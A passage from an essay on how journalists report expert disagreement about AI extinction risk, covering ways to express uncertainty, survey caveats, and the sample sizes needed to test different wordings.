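The last version is longer but still fits in a newspaper paragraph. It gives the spread of answers in numbers, the way of expressing uncertainty that van der Bles and colleagues found reduced trust the least. It also avoids presenting the median as a belief the researchers share. A careful writer would add that only about a tenth of the invited researchers responded and that the question did not specify a time frame.

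If writers also report what most experts accept, such as that AI already helps criminals commit fraud, readers can see that experts don't disagree about everything. Writers should also quote experts between the two extremes, not only those at either end.

All of this needs testing on warnings about AI. No published experiment seems to compare the effects of giving people a median estimate of extinction risk, a spread of estimates or a pair of opposing quotations, or to check whether people trust AI researchers less after learning how much they disagree. The company behind a warning may matter too, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Većkalov and colleagues found on belief in climate change (d = 0.06), researchers would need about 4,400 people for each wording they compare.
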